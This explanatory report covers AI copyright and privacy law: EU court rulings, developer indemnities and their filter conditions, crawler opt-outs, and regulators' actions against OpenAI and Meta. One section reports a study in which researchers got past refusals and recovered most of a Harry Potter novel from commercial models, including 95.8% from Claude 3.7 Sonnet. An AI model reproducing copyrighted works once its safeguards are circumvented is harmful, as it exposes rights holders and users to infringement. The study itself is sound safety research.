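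Courts elsewhere in Europe may push developers further. In November 2025 a Munich court held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for German song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced. An adviser to the EU's highest court later considered a Hungarian publisher's claim that Google's Gemini chatbot had reused its news articles, in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026). The complaint concerns articles that Gemini finds online while preparing an answer, so a filter aimed only at memorised text would not be enough. The opinion does not bind the court, but according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*, it signals that developers should stop their systems from reproducing articles.

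EU officials have also put some pressure on developers to filter outputs. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models was published in July 2025, six months after the agreement in *Concord*. Companies that sign its copyright chapter commit to taking reasonable steps against infringing outputs.

### How much of a book researchers could recover

Two sets of experiments help distinguish what a model has memorised from what its filters let through. In the first, published in May 2025 as *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues measured memorisation directly, without a filter affecting the results. They could do this because outsiders can download open-weight models and inspect the probability they give to each possible next token (a word or part of a word).

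A passage of 50 tokens counted as memorised if the model had a better than even chance of reproducing all of it. This is a demanding test, since the model must give each correct token a chance of about 98.6% on average (0.986 multiplied by itself 50 times is about 0.5). Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* by this measure, compared with 4.4% for an earlier Llama model of similar size. It had memorised far less of less famous books, including just 0.13% of the fantasy novel *Sandman Slim*.

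In January 2026, Ahmed Ahmed, Cooper and two colleagues published *Extracting books from production language models*, which tested four commercial models with their safeguards in place. The researchers measured how much of each book came back in long, nearly exact passages. These were the results for the same *Harry Potter* book:

| Model | Did researchers have to get past refusals first? | Share of the book recovered |
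|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% |

The researchers used different settings and amounts of effort for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank the companies' filters. *Harry Potter* is also an unusually easy case, because so many websites quote it. But the results show that refusal training can fail almost completely once someone gets past it. A program that compared Claude's output with the book should have stopped the answer long before the last chapter. GPT-4.1 did better partly because it eventually refused to continue.

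Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, so the agreement in *Concord* already required guardrails on it. The experiment shows that such a promise may do little to stop a determined user. It does not prove a breach, because the publishers' notice procedure covers lyrics and the agreement requires consistent safeguards rather than perfect ones. All four models are now old, and their successors may do better or worse.

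A developer can more plausibly blame the user for a copy if the user had to defeat a refusal to get it. That argument is harder to make about Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 3, which gave the researchers most of a novel without any such effort.

### Five promises to business customers

If courts accept that users are the ones who infringe, a business that uses a model to write its advertisements could be sued. Five developers offered to cover that risk within about six months of each other.

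Adobe was the first to promise to pay customers' legal costs, on 8 June 2023, for business customers of its image generator Firefly. Adobe said it had trained Firefly on licensed stock images and work that was openly licensed or out of copyright, which made the promise less risky. The indemnity covered only certain Firefly features under enterprise contracts.

Microsoft followed on 7 September 2023 with a promise to defend commercial customers of its Copilot assistants against copyright claims and pay any settlement or judgment. The promise covered only customers who "used the guardrails and content filters we have built into our products". In November, Microsoft extended it, with more conditions, to companies building their own products on OpenAI models through its Azure cloud service. For text products, those companies had to switch on the filter for protected material, instruct the model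 not to infringe, test the product for copied content and keep the results.

On 12 October 2023, Google made two promises to pay customers' legal costs. One covers claims that Google's use of training data infringed someone's rights, and the other covers claims over what listed products generate. Under Google's cloud terms, a customer loses the protection for outputs if it disables or bypasses Google's filters, or keeps using an output after the rights owner complains.

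OpenAI announced its "Copyright Shield" on 6 November 2023 for ChatGPT Enterprise and for developers who build on its models, but not for people using the free version of ChatGPT. Its service terms exclude customers who "disabled, ignored, or did not use any relevant citation, filtering or safety features". They also exclude outputs that the customer has modified, and cases where the customer knew or should have known that an output was likely to infringe.

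Anthropic announced its promise on 19 December 2023, two months after the music publishers sued. Its commercial terms cover claims over a customer's paid use of Claude and over the outputs, including claims about training data. The terms have no separate clause about switching off filters, but they protect only authorised use, and Anthropic's usage policy forbids customers from deliberately bypassing its safeguards.

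The standard contracts of Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic cap most other liability at about a year's fees, but exempt the indemnity from that cap. In return, the developer controls the defence and has to approve any settlement. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic exclude trade mark claims that arise because a customer used an output as branding or otherwise in trade. Developers revise their terms, and large customers negotiate their own, so the contract that the customer signed governs any dispute.

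### A retailer sued over a jingle

Suppose a furniture retailer pays a developer $60,000 a year and uses its model to write a radio jingle. The model returns eight lines of a copyrighted song. Nobody at the retailer recognises them, and the advertisement runs for a month. The song's publisher sues the retailer, which spends $400,000 defending the case and another $50,000 settling it. US copyright law does not require intent, so the retailer's ignorance is no defence, though it may reduce the damages.

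If the retailer kept the filters on, it notifies the developer and hands over the case. The developer pays the full $450,000, which is seven and a half times the annual fee, though the retailer still loses the advertisement and some staff time. If the indemnity were capped at a year's fees, the retailer would have to pay $390,000 itself.

If the marketing team had switched off the matching filter because it kept blocking ordinary slogans, the publisher's claim would be the same, but the developer could refuse to help, leaving the retailer to pay the whole $450,000. Under wording like OpenAI's, the retailer could argue that the filter was not "relevant" because it would have missed this song anyway, but the retailer would have to prove that in a dispute with the developer while defending itself against the publisher.

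Even with the filters on, the retailer could lose protection by rewriting two of the lines, continuing to run the advertisement after the publisher complains, or asking for a jingle that copies a named song.

The filter condition matters to the developer because it has many such customers. If it has 10,000, each with a 1 in 500 chance of a $450,000 case in a given year, it should expect to pay for 20 cases that year, costing $9 million. If filters cut that chance to 1 in 5,000, it should expect two cases, costing $900,000. The condition gives customers a financial reason to use safeguards they might otherwise find annoying.

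### Why developers made these promises

No agency required any of the five indemnities, and the EU AI Act does not require them either. The likely explanations are fear of lawsuits and competition for business customers.

The early suits by programmers, artists and authors gave customers, as well as developers, reason to worry. When Microsoft announced its promise, it said customers were asking whether they could use its Copilots without the risk of copyright claims. A developer's fear of being sued cannot explain these promises on its own, because an indemnity exposes the developer to costs that its customers would otherwise bear.

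Competition explains why developers responded to that worry by promising to pay customers' legal costs. They made these promises mainly to paying business customers, who are most likely to have lawyers review a contract. Five companies did so in just over six months, which looks more like matching a rival's offer than reacting to separate legal threats. Software companies had also offered indemnities for patent and copyright claims long before generative AI, so corporate buyers expected them. Microsoft described its promise as an extension of the protection it already gave.

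Competition was therefore probably the more direct cause, but developers could compete by offering these promises because lawsuits had made customers nervous. The exclusions reflect the developers' own fear of being sued. The promises may also have cost developers fairly little, since copyright owners have mostly sued developers rather than the businesses that use their models.

Customer pressure to offer indemnities spread faster than the agreement in *Concord*, which binds only Anthropic. A rival could copy an indemnity by changing its standard contract, and had reason to once customers started comparing offers. But people who use free chatbots usually have no indemnity, even though the model might give them the same copied passage that a paying customer would get.

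### Insurers step back

A customer without an indemnity may be able to claim on its own insurance. Standard US business liability policies often cover copyright infringement in a company's advertisements, which could include the retailer's jingle, but insurers have begun to exclude AI from that coverage.

Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. One removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims that arise from generative AI. A narrower one removes only the cover for "personal and advertising injury", which would otherwise apply to the jingle. Insurers choose whether to add either exclusion, so one retailer could be covered while another with a similar policy is not.

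In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US state regulators for permission to use AI exclusions. Berkley's proposed wording was especially broad, excluding claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions. Other insurers have started to sell separate policies for AI errors, so a business may still be able to buy cover at an extra cost.

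These exclusions make a developer's indemnity more valuable and make it riskier for a customer to switch off the filters. They also make customers more dependent on the developer's ability to pay. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in the pirated books case. A large developer could easily afford to defend one retailer out of its own funds, but a small developer facing many claims at once might not be able to keep its promise.

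## Opt-outs for publishers and artists

Publishers and artists can use an opt-out to ask developers to keep a work out of the training data, whereas an output filter works on a model that has already learned from a copyrighted text. Since 2023, most large developers have given website owners some way to opt out, and EU law now requires developers to respect certain requests.

### How a website turns away a crawler

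Developers collect much of their text with crawlers, programs that move from page to page and copy what they find. A website's owner can post a text file called robots.txt, which lists the parts of the site that particular crawlers should avoid. Site owners have used these files since 1994, at first mainly to manage search engines. To refuse GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, the owner adds one line naming it and another disallowing every page. OpenAI uses a different crawler for search, so a newspaper can refuse training and still appear in ChatGPT's search results.

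Google's opt-out, Google-Extended, is a name that site owners can put in robots.txt, not a separate crawler. Google's ordinary crawler still copies the page for search, but Google promises not to train future Gemini models on it. The setting did not cover the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, which later led to a separate dispute.

A robots.txt file is only a request, and a crawler that ignores it can still download the page. The file also covers only the website it is on, so a newspaper can't use it to protect an article that someone has copied elsewhere. An illustrator who posts on a large platform usually can't edit the platform's file. When researchers at the University of California San Diego and the University of Chicago surveyed just over 200 professional artists, more than 60% were unfamiliar with robots.txt.

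Some tools let artists opt out image by image. In December 2022 Stability AI said it would not train Stable Diffusion 3 on images that their creators had listed on Have I Been Trained, a website run by the start-up Spawning. The list held more than 80 million works by March 2023, but it affects only developers that choose to check it.

None of these methods removes a work from a model already trained on it. During training, each text slightly adjusts billions of numbers, and every other text adjusts the same numbers, so there is no separate copy to delete. The developer can retrain the model without the text, which is very expensive, or add a filter that hides it. When OpenAI published its instructions for blocking GPTBot in August 2023, GPT-4 had already been out for five months. A newspaper that blocked the crawler that day did not change what GPT-4 had learned from its earlier articles.

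### The European rule

In the EU, an opt-out can have legal force. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to works copy them for text and data mining. The directive defines mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form", as quoted by Szpunar. Legislators may not have had chatbots in mind, since they passed the directive before generative AI took off, as IAPP's *The EU AI Act and copyrights compliance* notes.

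Article 4 of the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive lets developers copy works for text and data mining unless the copyright owner has expressly reserved that right "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for material online. A developer can therefore copy an unreserved article for free but needs a licence for a reserved one. Article 3 gives research organisations a separate permission that owners cannot refuse.

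A copyright owner who thinks a developer ignored an opt-out has to sue in a national court. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act added duties that a regulator can enforce. Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect opt-outs, and must publish a summary of the content used to train the model.

A recital to the Act, which explains the law but is not itself binding, applies the copyright duty wherever the training took place. This could fill a large gap because copyright law is national, which is why Getty had to drop its main claim over training in the UK. A developer that trains in Texas may be out of reach of a European copyright suit, but it still needs a copyright policy if it offers the model in the EU.

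### What the code of practice adds

The copyright chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice explains how a provider can meet this duty. Signatories agree to follow robots.txt, avoid known pirate sites, respect paywalls and give copyright owners a contact for complaints. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act.

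Article 53 of the EU AI Act still binds Meta and xAI, though they can comply by means other than the code of practice. The AI Office can now enforce it, including through fines. Providers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The Act does not give publishers their own claim for damages, so a publisher that wants money still has to sue for copyright infringement.

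The code also commits signatories to follow other opt-out methods once developers and copyright owners have generally agreed on them at EU level. The Commission opened a consultation on a list of such methods on 1 December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission opened consultation on guidance on machine-readable opt-out protocols*. The consultation covered seven methods. De Champris (2026), in *Copyright & AI*, reports that participants disagreed so widely at the first workshop, in June 2026, that the Commission delayed the second.

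De Champris, who writes for a technology industry project, objects to methods that attach an opt-out to each image or file, because websites routinely remove that information. The objection has some merit, but the alternative is a website-wide file that many artists cannot edit. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a submission from the non-profit behind the widely used free licences, says there is no agreed standard and developers do not respect existing tools. It calls for an EU register of opt-outs.

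The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains many of the web's technical standards, has been trying to define a common vocabulary for stating preferences about how AI uses content. By December 2025 its draft contained only two terms, "Foundation Model Production" and "Search", and members were not close to agreeing on either, according to Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025). The internet company Cloudflare and a group of online publishers have each launched their own system.

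### What European courts have decided

*Kneschke v. LAION* concerned the meaning of "machine-readable". LAION, a German non-profit, built a free dataset of more than 5.85 billion pairs of images and descriptions, which developers can use to train image generators. In 2021 it downloaded a photograph by Robert Kneschke from a stock agency's website to check that the image matched its description. The agency's terms prohibited automated downloading, but they were written in ordinary prose.

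The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION in September 2024 under the research exception. It suggested that an opt-out written in ordinary prose might count as machine-readable, since language models can understand it. On 10 December 2025 the appeals court also ruled for LAION but took a stricter view of machine-readability. Open Future explains that software must be able to recognise the opt-out and skip the work automatically, using the technology available at the time. The agency's terms failed that test in 2021, though the same words might pass it today.

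Courts in other countries have set different standards for a valid opt-out. An Amsterdam court required a signal that automated systems could detect and process, while a Danish court accepted a ban written into a website's data policy. The Hamburg appeals court left open whether the exception covers later training of generative models, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *Robert Kneschke v LAION* (2025). Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's appeal on 3 September 2026, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Fotograf klagt am Bundesgerichtshof gegen KI-Training* (2026). Its ruling is due on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

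GEMA, which collects royalties for more than 100,000 German songwriters, composers and publishers, sued OpenAI in November 2024 over the lyrics to nine songs. A year later, in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the Munich Regional Court ruled that the lyrics memorised inside OpenAI's models were themselves infringing copies, and that the mining exception did not cover them. On that reasoning, a developer needs a licence for any work its model memorises, even if the owner never opted out.

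TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* reports that the Munich Regional Court ordered OpenAI to stop infringing and to disclose information, and left damages to be decided later. The court accepted that developers cannot easily remove training data from a finished model, but still made OpenAI responsible for preventing further infringements. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that this may require filters, licences or retraining. OpenAI appealed in December 2025, so the ruling is not final.

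The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has not yet ruled on generative AI. A Hungarian court referred the first such case, *Like Company v. Google*, in April 2025. In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the court not to answer the questions about training, because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. But he added that the mining exception generally allows such training (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026).

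The judges are still deliberating. If they agree with Szpunar, a publisher's control over training in the EU will depend heavily on a valid opt-out. Szpunar would give publishers more protection when a chatbot retrieves an article to answer a question. They could object if the chatbot got around a barrier such as a paywall, or if the answer reused the article's wording so recognisably that readers no longer needed the original.

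### No right to opt out in the United States

US copyright law has no opt-out like the one in Article 4. If training on a book is fair use, the developer can legally do it even if the author objects. If it is not fair use, the developer needs permission whether or not the author has objected. The rulings for Anthropic and Meta on training therefore gave authors no way to keep their next book out of a model, and neither did the *Bartz* settlement.

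Some website owners have tried to enforce robots.txt through other laws. Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET and Mashable, argued that OpenAI had broken the US law against bypassing digital locks by ignoring the publisher's robots.txt files. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed that claim because robots.txt is only a request to crawlers and doesn't control access. Reddit relied on its user agreement instead when it sued Anthropic in June 2025. It alleged that Anthropic's bots had visited its site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them from doing so.

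### Whether crawlers obey

Opt-outs spread quickly once developers named their crawlers. Richard Fletcher of the Reuters Institute found that by the end of 2023, 48% of the most-used news websites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers and 24% blocked Google's AI crawler. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of text in several large training collections that was restricted from AI crawlers rose from almost nothing to more than 5%, according to figures in *terms.txt* (2026). For text from the most actively maintained sites, the share was more than a quarter.

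*Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60% of reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. A developer that obeys these opt-outs and buys no licences therefore gets a less reliable selection of news, which gives it a reason to buy licences or ignore the opt-outs.

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) tested compliance directly. The researchers changed the robots.txt files on their institution's websites and tracked 130 self-identified bots for 40 days. When the file banned a bot from the whole site, they measured compliance as the share of the bot's requests that were for robots.txt. A bot that read the file 10 times and opened 30 other pages would score 0.25, and a fully obedient bot would score 1.

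Bots were most likely to obey a robots.txt instruction to slow down and least likely to obey a complete ban, the instruction that matters most to publishers who want to opt out. OpenAI's GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Amazon's crawler all made notable efforts to comply. AI search crawlers also scored fairly well on compliance, but they rarely checked robots.txt, so some may have complied by accident.

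These results make the industry as a whole look more compliant than it is, because a scraper that plans to ignore the rules has little reason to identify itself. Some scrapers also pretend to be a well-known crawler, which can make a compliant developer appear to be breaking the rules. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots, reported that the share of AI bot visits ignoring robots.txt rose from 3.3% in late 2024 to about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit profits when publishers worry about scraping, but its figures are compatible with the experiment, because the best-known training crawlers can mostly follow robots.txt while other bots ignore it.

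### What training summaries reveal

A publisher can check its own server logs, but it cannot see what a developer got from older datasets or from copies on other sites. Published training summaries should help, but so far they have revealed little.

The European Commission's template for the Article 53 summary requires large developers to list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. A small publisher that is not on the list can't tell whether the developer skipped its site or took less from it than from others. The template does not require a list of individual works, so a novelist can learn little from the summary about whether a particular book was used.

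California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the data, whether it contains copyrighted material and whether the developer bought or licensed it. OpenAI and Anthropic responded with short summaries that describe broad categories, such as public web pages, third-party data, users' conversations and synthetic data. An author cannot tell from either summary whether a particular book is in the training set.

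xAI sued California over the law in December 2025, arguing that it would force the company to give away trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law.

Discovery in *Bartz* revealed far more than the summaries do, but it took a year of litigation and exposed only one company. The summaries cover many companies and cost authors nothing, but regulators would have to require much more detail in them before an author could tell whether a developer had ignored an opt-out.

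### Google's search crawler and the UK order

Many publishers find Google's crawlers the hardest to refuse because the same crawlers collect pages for both search and AI answers. A publisher that blocks them may disappear from the search engine that brings it most of its readers. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) criticises Szpunar for concluding that publishers have a strong bargaining position despite having recorded this problem.

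The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) used its powers over dominant technology companies to make Google offer publishers an opt-out. It designated Google in October 2025, proposed the opt-out on 28 January 2026 and imposed it on 3 June. Under the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), Google must let publishers withhold their pages both from training and from use in AI answers, and it cannot lower their ordinary search ranking for doing so. Google has nine months to make the control work page by page, according to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today*.

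Google announced in March, after the CMA's proposal, that it was developing a control to let publishers opt out of its AI answers. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* that Google launched a worldwide version on the day of the UK order. The order may well have prompted the launch, although the European Commission was already investigating the same conduct. Publishers may still hesitate to opt out, since they would lose their place in the answers that readers see first. In July the Commission sent them a questionnaire asking whether they would use the control.

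### Who caused the opt-outs

The earlier opt-outs are harder to trace to either lawsuits or regulation. They came years after the copyright directive, but close to both the first lawsuits and the negotiations over the AI Act.

| Date | Lawsuits and laws | Opt-outs |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | EU adopts the copyright directive | |
| June 2021 | Deadline for EU countries to put it into national law | |
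| November 2022 | Programmers sue over an AI coding tool | |
| December 2022 | | Stability AI offers artists an opt-out |
| January 2023 | Artists sue Stability AI | |
| June 2023 | European Parliament adopts its version of the AI Act; authors sue OpenAI | |
| August 2023 | | OpenAI explains how to block GPTBot |
| September 2023 | | Google introduces Google-Extended |
| December 2023 | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act | |
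| August 2025 | Article 53 starts to apply | |
| June 2026 | CMA orders Google to offer an opt-out | Google offers one worldwide |

The directive alone is unlikely to have prompted OpenAI and Google to introduce their opt-out controls. They did so more than two years after the deadline for putting the directive into national law, and they offered the controls everywhere rather than only in Europe. Wolters Kluwer's *Generative AI and copyright* described the major AI companies as largely silent in the debate over how opt-outs should work.

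The AI Act's duty to respect opt-outs also came too late to have prompted those from OpenAI and Google. The Parliament's June 2023 text would have required developers to summarise their copyrighted training data, but negotiators added the duty to respect opt-outs only in the December agreement. The two companies might have anticipated it, and European privacy regulators were separately pressing OpenAI over personal data.

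The timing of these opt-outs fits lawsuits better than regulation as an explanation. OpenAI published its GPTBot instructions less than six weeks after authors first sued it. Six weeks is little time to design a new policy, but OpenAI had been a defendant in the programmers' case since November 2022. Stability made its offer to artists a month before artists sued it, so it could have been trying to avoid a suit, though artists had also been protesting publicly for months. Google said publishers wanted more choice and control, and developers had a commercial reason to listen because they were starting to negotiate licences with some of the same publishers.

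Most likely, lawsuits and public complaints together led developers to offer opt-outs, and the AI Act later made them harder to withdraw in Europe. Without a legal duty, a developer can let a promise lapse. In May 2024 OpenAI said it was building Media Manager, a tool that would let creators identify their works and choose whether to allow training on them. No court or regulator had ordered OpenAI to build the tool, and it missed its goal of having it ready by 2025.

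## European privacy regulators, ChatGPT and Meta

Copyright opt-outs protect works, but training data also contains personal information such as names, opinions and photographs. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about any identifiable person, even if it is already public. National regulators enforce it and can order a company to stop using personal data. Italy's regulator ordered OpenAI to do so in 2023. A year later, Ireland's regulator got Meta to postpone a training run without issuing an order.

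### When a developer can train on personal data

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. A developer could ask people for consent, but it can't ask everyone mentioned on the web. It could rely on a contract, but only for data it needs to provide a service the person signed up for. Most developers therefore rely on "legitimate interest", which lets a company use data without consent as long as it has a lawful aim, it needs the data to achieve that aim, and people's interests and rights do not outweigh the aim.

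People can object to a use of their data that rests on legitimate interest, so it matters whether they know about the training and how easily they can object. The company must also be able to prove that it follows the law, so a regulator can find a breach simply because the company has no record of choosing a legal basis.

A company with a main office in the EU deals mostly with the privacy regulator of the country where that office is located, under what is called the one-stop-shop. Meta's regulator is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). If a company has no EU office, each national regulator can act against it separately. OpenAI had no EU office in March 2023.

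### Italy stops ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers, 440 of them in Italy. Press reports about the bug led the Italian regulator, the Garante, to investigate, and on 30 March its president signed an emergency order requiring OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy.

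The bug prompted the order, but the legal grounds were much wider. Liguori and Foco (2023) list four in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*. OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data and had no proper legal basis for training on it. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, which breached the GDPR's accuracy requirement. OpenAI also did not check users' ages, although its terms limited the service to people aged 13 or over.

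The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and on 31 March the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy. OpenAI's managers met the Garante by video on 5 April. Six days later, the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions, seven of which OpenAI had to meet by 30 April to resume the service. The table combines some of these conditions and lists OpenAI's responses, as recorded in the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

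| What the Garante required | Deadline in 2023 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the training to users and non-users | 30 April | Published a new privacy notice and linked to it from the sign-up page |
| Let both groups object to training on their data | 30 April | Added online forms |
| Correct false personal data, or erase it if correction is impossible | 30 April | Took requests by form or email, but was still researching how to make corrections |
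| Stop using contract as the basis for training on users' data | 30 April | Chose legitimate interest |
| Ask users their age and turn away minors | 30 April | Blocked under-13s and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm a parent's consent |
| Verify users' ages | Plan by 31 May, start by 30 September | Hired Yoti, an age-checking company |
| Run a media campaign agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Bought newspaper notices and gave an interview without prior agreement |

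ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, four weeks after OpenAI blocked it. OpenAI said it had "addressed or clarified the issues", according to Chan's *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands* (2023).

The order very likely caused these changes, since OpenAI was following a list and a deadline that the regulator had set. The Garante required the objection form only for people connecting from Italy, but OpenAI offered it across Europe, where the same law applied and other regulators were starting to investigate. On 25 April OpenAI also gave users worldwide a setting that kept their chats out of training. The Garante probably deserves only part of the credit for that setting, because business customers wanted to protect confidential information. The Yoti checks are easier to attribute to the Garante, because OpenAI introduced them only in Italy.

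The changes had obvious gaps. A child could get past the first age check by typing a false date of birth. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) confirmed that the objection form worked, but doubted whether submitting it changed anything inside the system.

The Garante acted ten days after the bug, using press reports and what OpenAI had published. It learned most of the details later, when OpenAI answered its questions in May and November 2023. Unlike the authors who sued in *Bartz*, it got the changes it sought before gathering most of the evidence, and it could have OpenAI explain much of the product.

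### The fine and the Court of Rome

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 and ordered it to run a six-month publicity campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. The fine, about 1.6% of OpenAI's 2023 turnover, consisted of €9 million for failures over legal basis, transparency and age checks, €5.68 million for not running the 2023 media campaign properly, and €320,000 for not reporting the data breach to the Garante.

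OpenAI argued that it had launched ChatGPT as a free research preview and that the GDPR applied only once Europeans adopted it as a service. The company had started documenting its legal basis in January 2023, six weeks after the launch. The Garante replied that a company has to comply before it uses personal data, however popular the product turns out to be.

OpenAI asked a court in Rome to annul the decision. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled both the fine and the publicity campaign because the Garante no longer had the power to impose them.

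On 15 February 2024 the DPC recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU establishment. The Garante had opened its formal case three weeks earlier but did not decide it until November. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, said in a 2019 opinion that a pending case moves to the new lead regulator if a company opens its main EU office before a final decision.

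The Garante had sent Ireland only the breaches it thought were continuing and kept those that had finished before February 2024, because it read the 2019 opinion as covering only continuing breaches. But the opinion described its subject as "mainly" continuing breaches, and the judge took that word to mean that finished ones could be transferred too. She also objected that a court would have to examine the breaches before it could decide which regulator was in charge.

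The court did not consider OpenAI's nine other arguments, including those about whether the company had broken the law. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), expects the DPC to take up the allegations. *Establish, Then Escape*, a critique of the judgment, questions whether it can, because OpenAI had no Irish office when it launched ChatGPT. If it cannot, a developer could launch in Europe without an office there, open one before any regulator finishes its case, and avoid a penalty for everything it did before the office opened.

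Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that this was the only final GDPR decision in Europe about the launch of generative AI. When the ruling came out, the Garante had not decided whether to appeal. The case did not cover the 2023 emergency order, which was the action that changed ChatGPT. Under the one-stop-shop, a national regulator can still take provisional measures when it needs to act urgently.

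### Meta postpones its training

In March 2024 Meta told the DPC that it planned to train its language model on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram in the EU. Meta then told users that training would start on 26 June and that they could object. On 6 June noyb, a privacy group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, filed complaints in 11 European countries. It argued that Meta needed people's consent, that "AI technology" was too vague a purpose, and that Meta had made it hard to object. Users had to find a form and explain how the training would affect them.

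Meta paused the plan on 14 June. The Data Protection Commission attributes the decision to its "intensive engagement" with Meta in *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024). The UK's privacy regulator had also asked for a pause, according to *Meta pauses plans to train AI using European users’ data* (2024). Meta blamed the regulators too, although it had a political reason to do so. Better evidence that the regulators caused the pause is that Meta stopped only in the EU and the UK, where they had asked it to.

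The noyb complaints probably contributed to Meta's decision to pause training. They arrived eight days before the pause and required 11 regulators to respond. But the DPC had already found problems with Meta's plan, and noyb had no power to stop the training on its own.

In September 2024 the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board for a common position on training. The board's opinion, issued that December, accepted that legitimate interest could justify training on personal data, but told regulators to examine each case. Meta then revised its plan. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists what had changed by 21 May 2025:

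- Meta had notified all users in both 2024 and 2025, and gave them more time before training began.
- The objection form was easier to use, worked inside the apps and had been available for more than a year.
- Meta had added measures to remove identifying details, filter the training data and filter the model's output.
- It had rewritten its risk assessments and had to report in October on how well the safeguards worked.

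Meta started training on 27 May 2025, eleven months later than planned. It still relied on legitimate interest, so noyb had not won its main demand. In *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data*, Barczentewicz read the DPC's statement as implying that the regulator did not object to this legal basis.

### The Cologne injunction case

In mid-May 2025 the consumer association of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an interim injunction to stop the training. German law allows such associations to sue on behalf of consumers without having been harmed themselves. The court heard the case on 22 May and refused the injunction the next day.

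The judges made only a provisional assessment, as is normal in urgent cases. They accepted that training an AI model was a legitimate aim. They found that Meta had no equally effective method that was less intrusive, because it could not reliably anonymise so much data.

The court then weighed Meta's interests against those of its users. The posts were already public, and search engines could find them. Meta had said it would leave out identifiers such as names and email addresses. It had told users about the training, and they could object or make their posts private. Given these facts, the court decided that Meta's interests prevailed.

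Sensitive information was a harder problem because the GDPR generally bans its use without a special justification. Public posts reveal the health and politics of their authors, and often of other people. The court reasoned that, for people mentioned in someone else's post, the ban would apply only once they asked for their information to be removed.

The association also relied on the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms, which restricts combining personal data from different services. The court rejected this argument too, because Meta was not linking a person's Facebook data to their Instagram data.

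The regulator's earlier success made this lawsuit harder to win. Meta had since improved the plan it paused, with better notices, an easier form and more filters, and the court counted some of those improvements in Meta's favour. A suit against the original plan in June 2024 might have gone differently, so the case does not prove courts are weaker than regulators. But the court could only block the training or let it go ahead, while the DPC could negotiate over the details.

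The court was much faster, ruling in less than two weeks. Its decision also affected Hamburg's data protection authority, which had been preparing emergency action against Meta for German users and dropped it on the day training began. The association could not appeal the interim ruling, though it could still bring a full case.

### What stayed in the models

Neither regulator got personal data removed from a model already trained on it. A person who objects before Meta's training starts can keep their posts out of it, but a later objection affects only future training. The Hamburg data protection authority (2024) therefore urged users to object before the original start date.

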